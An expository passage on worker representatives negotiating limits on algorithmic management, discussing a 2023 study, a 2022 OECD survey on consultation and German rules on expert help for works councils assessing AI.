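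There is little evidence on whether such agreements work. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) describes how worker representatives in German and Norwegian service workplaces used co-determination and data protection rights to negotiate limits on the monitoring of individuals. The study is reasonable evidence that representatives with legal rights can change what a system may do, but it doesn't show whether the limits improved decisions or reduced errors.

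In 2022, the OECD surveyed about 5,300 workers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries. Those whose employers consulted them about new technology were more positive about AI's effects on their performance and working conditions. Consultation may have helped, but employers who consult their staff probably treat them better in other ways too. A better test would be to introduce the same system at several branches, give the staff at half of them a say in its limits, and compare the errors a year later.

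Representatives also need to know enough to use whatever rights they have. Hondrich and Mollen want them involved early because an organisation decides at the outset whether the system will support people or replace their judgement. They warn that a system can take over knowledge that employees used to hold, such as how hiring works, and weaken employees' position in later negotiations. They recommend training for representatives and help from outside experts. German law already makes expert help easier to get. Since 2021, it has treated an expert as necessary when a works council has to assess the use of AI, so the employer can't refuse to pay by arguing that the council could have managed without one.
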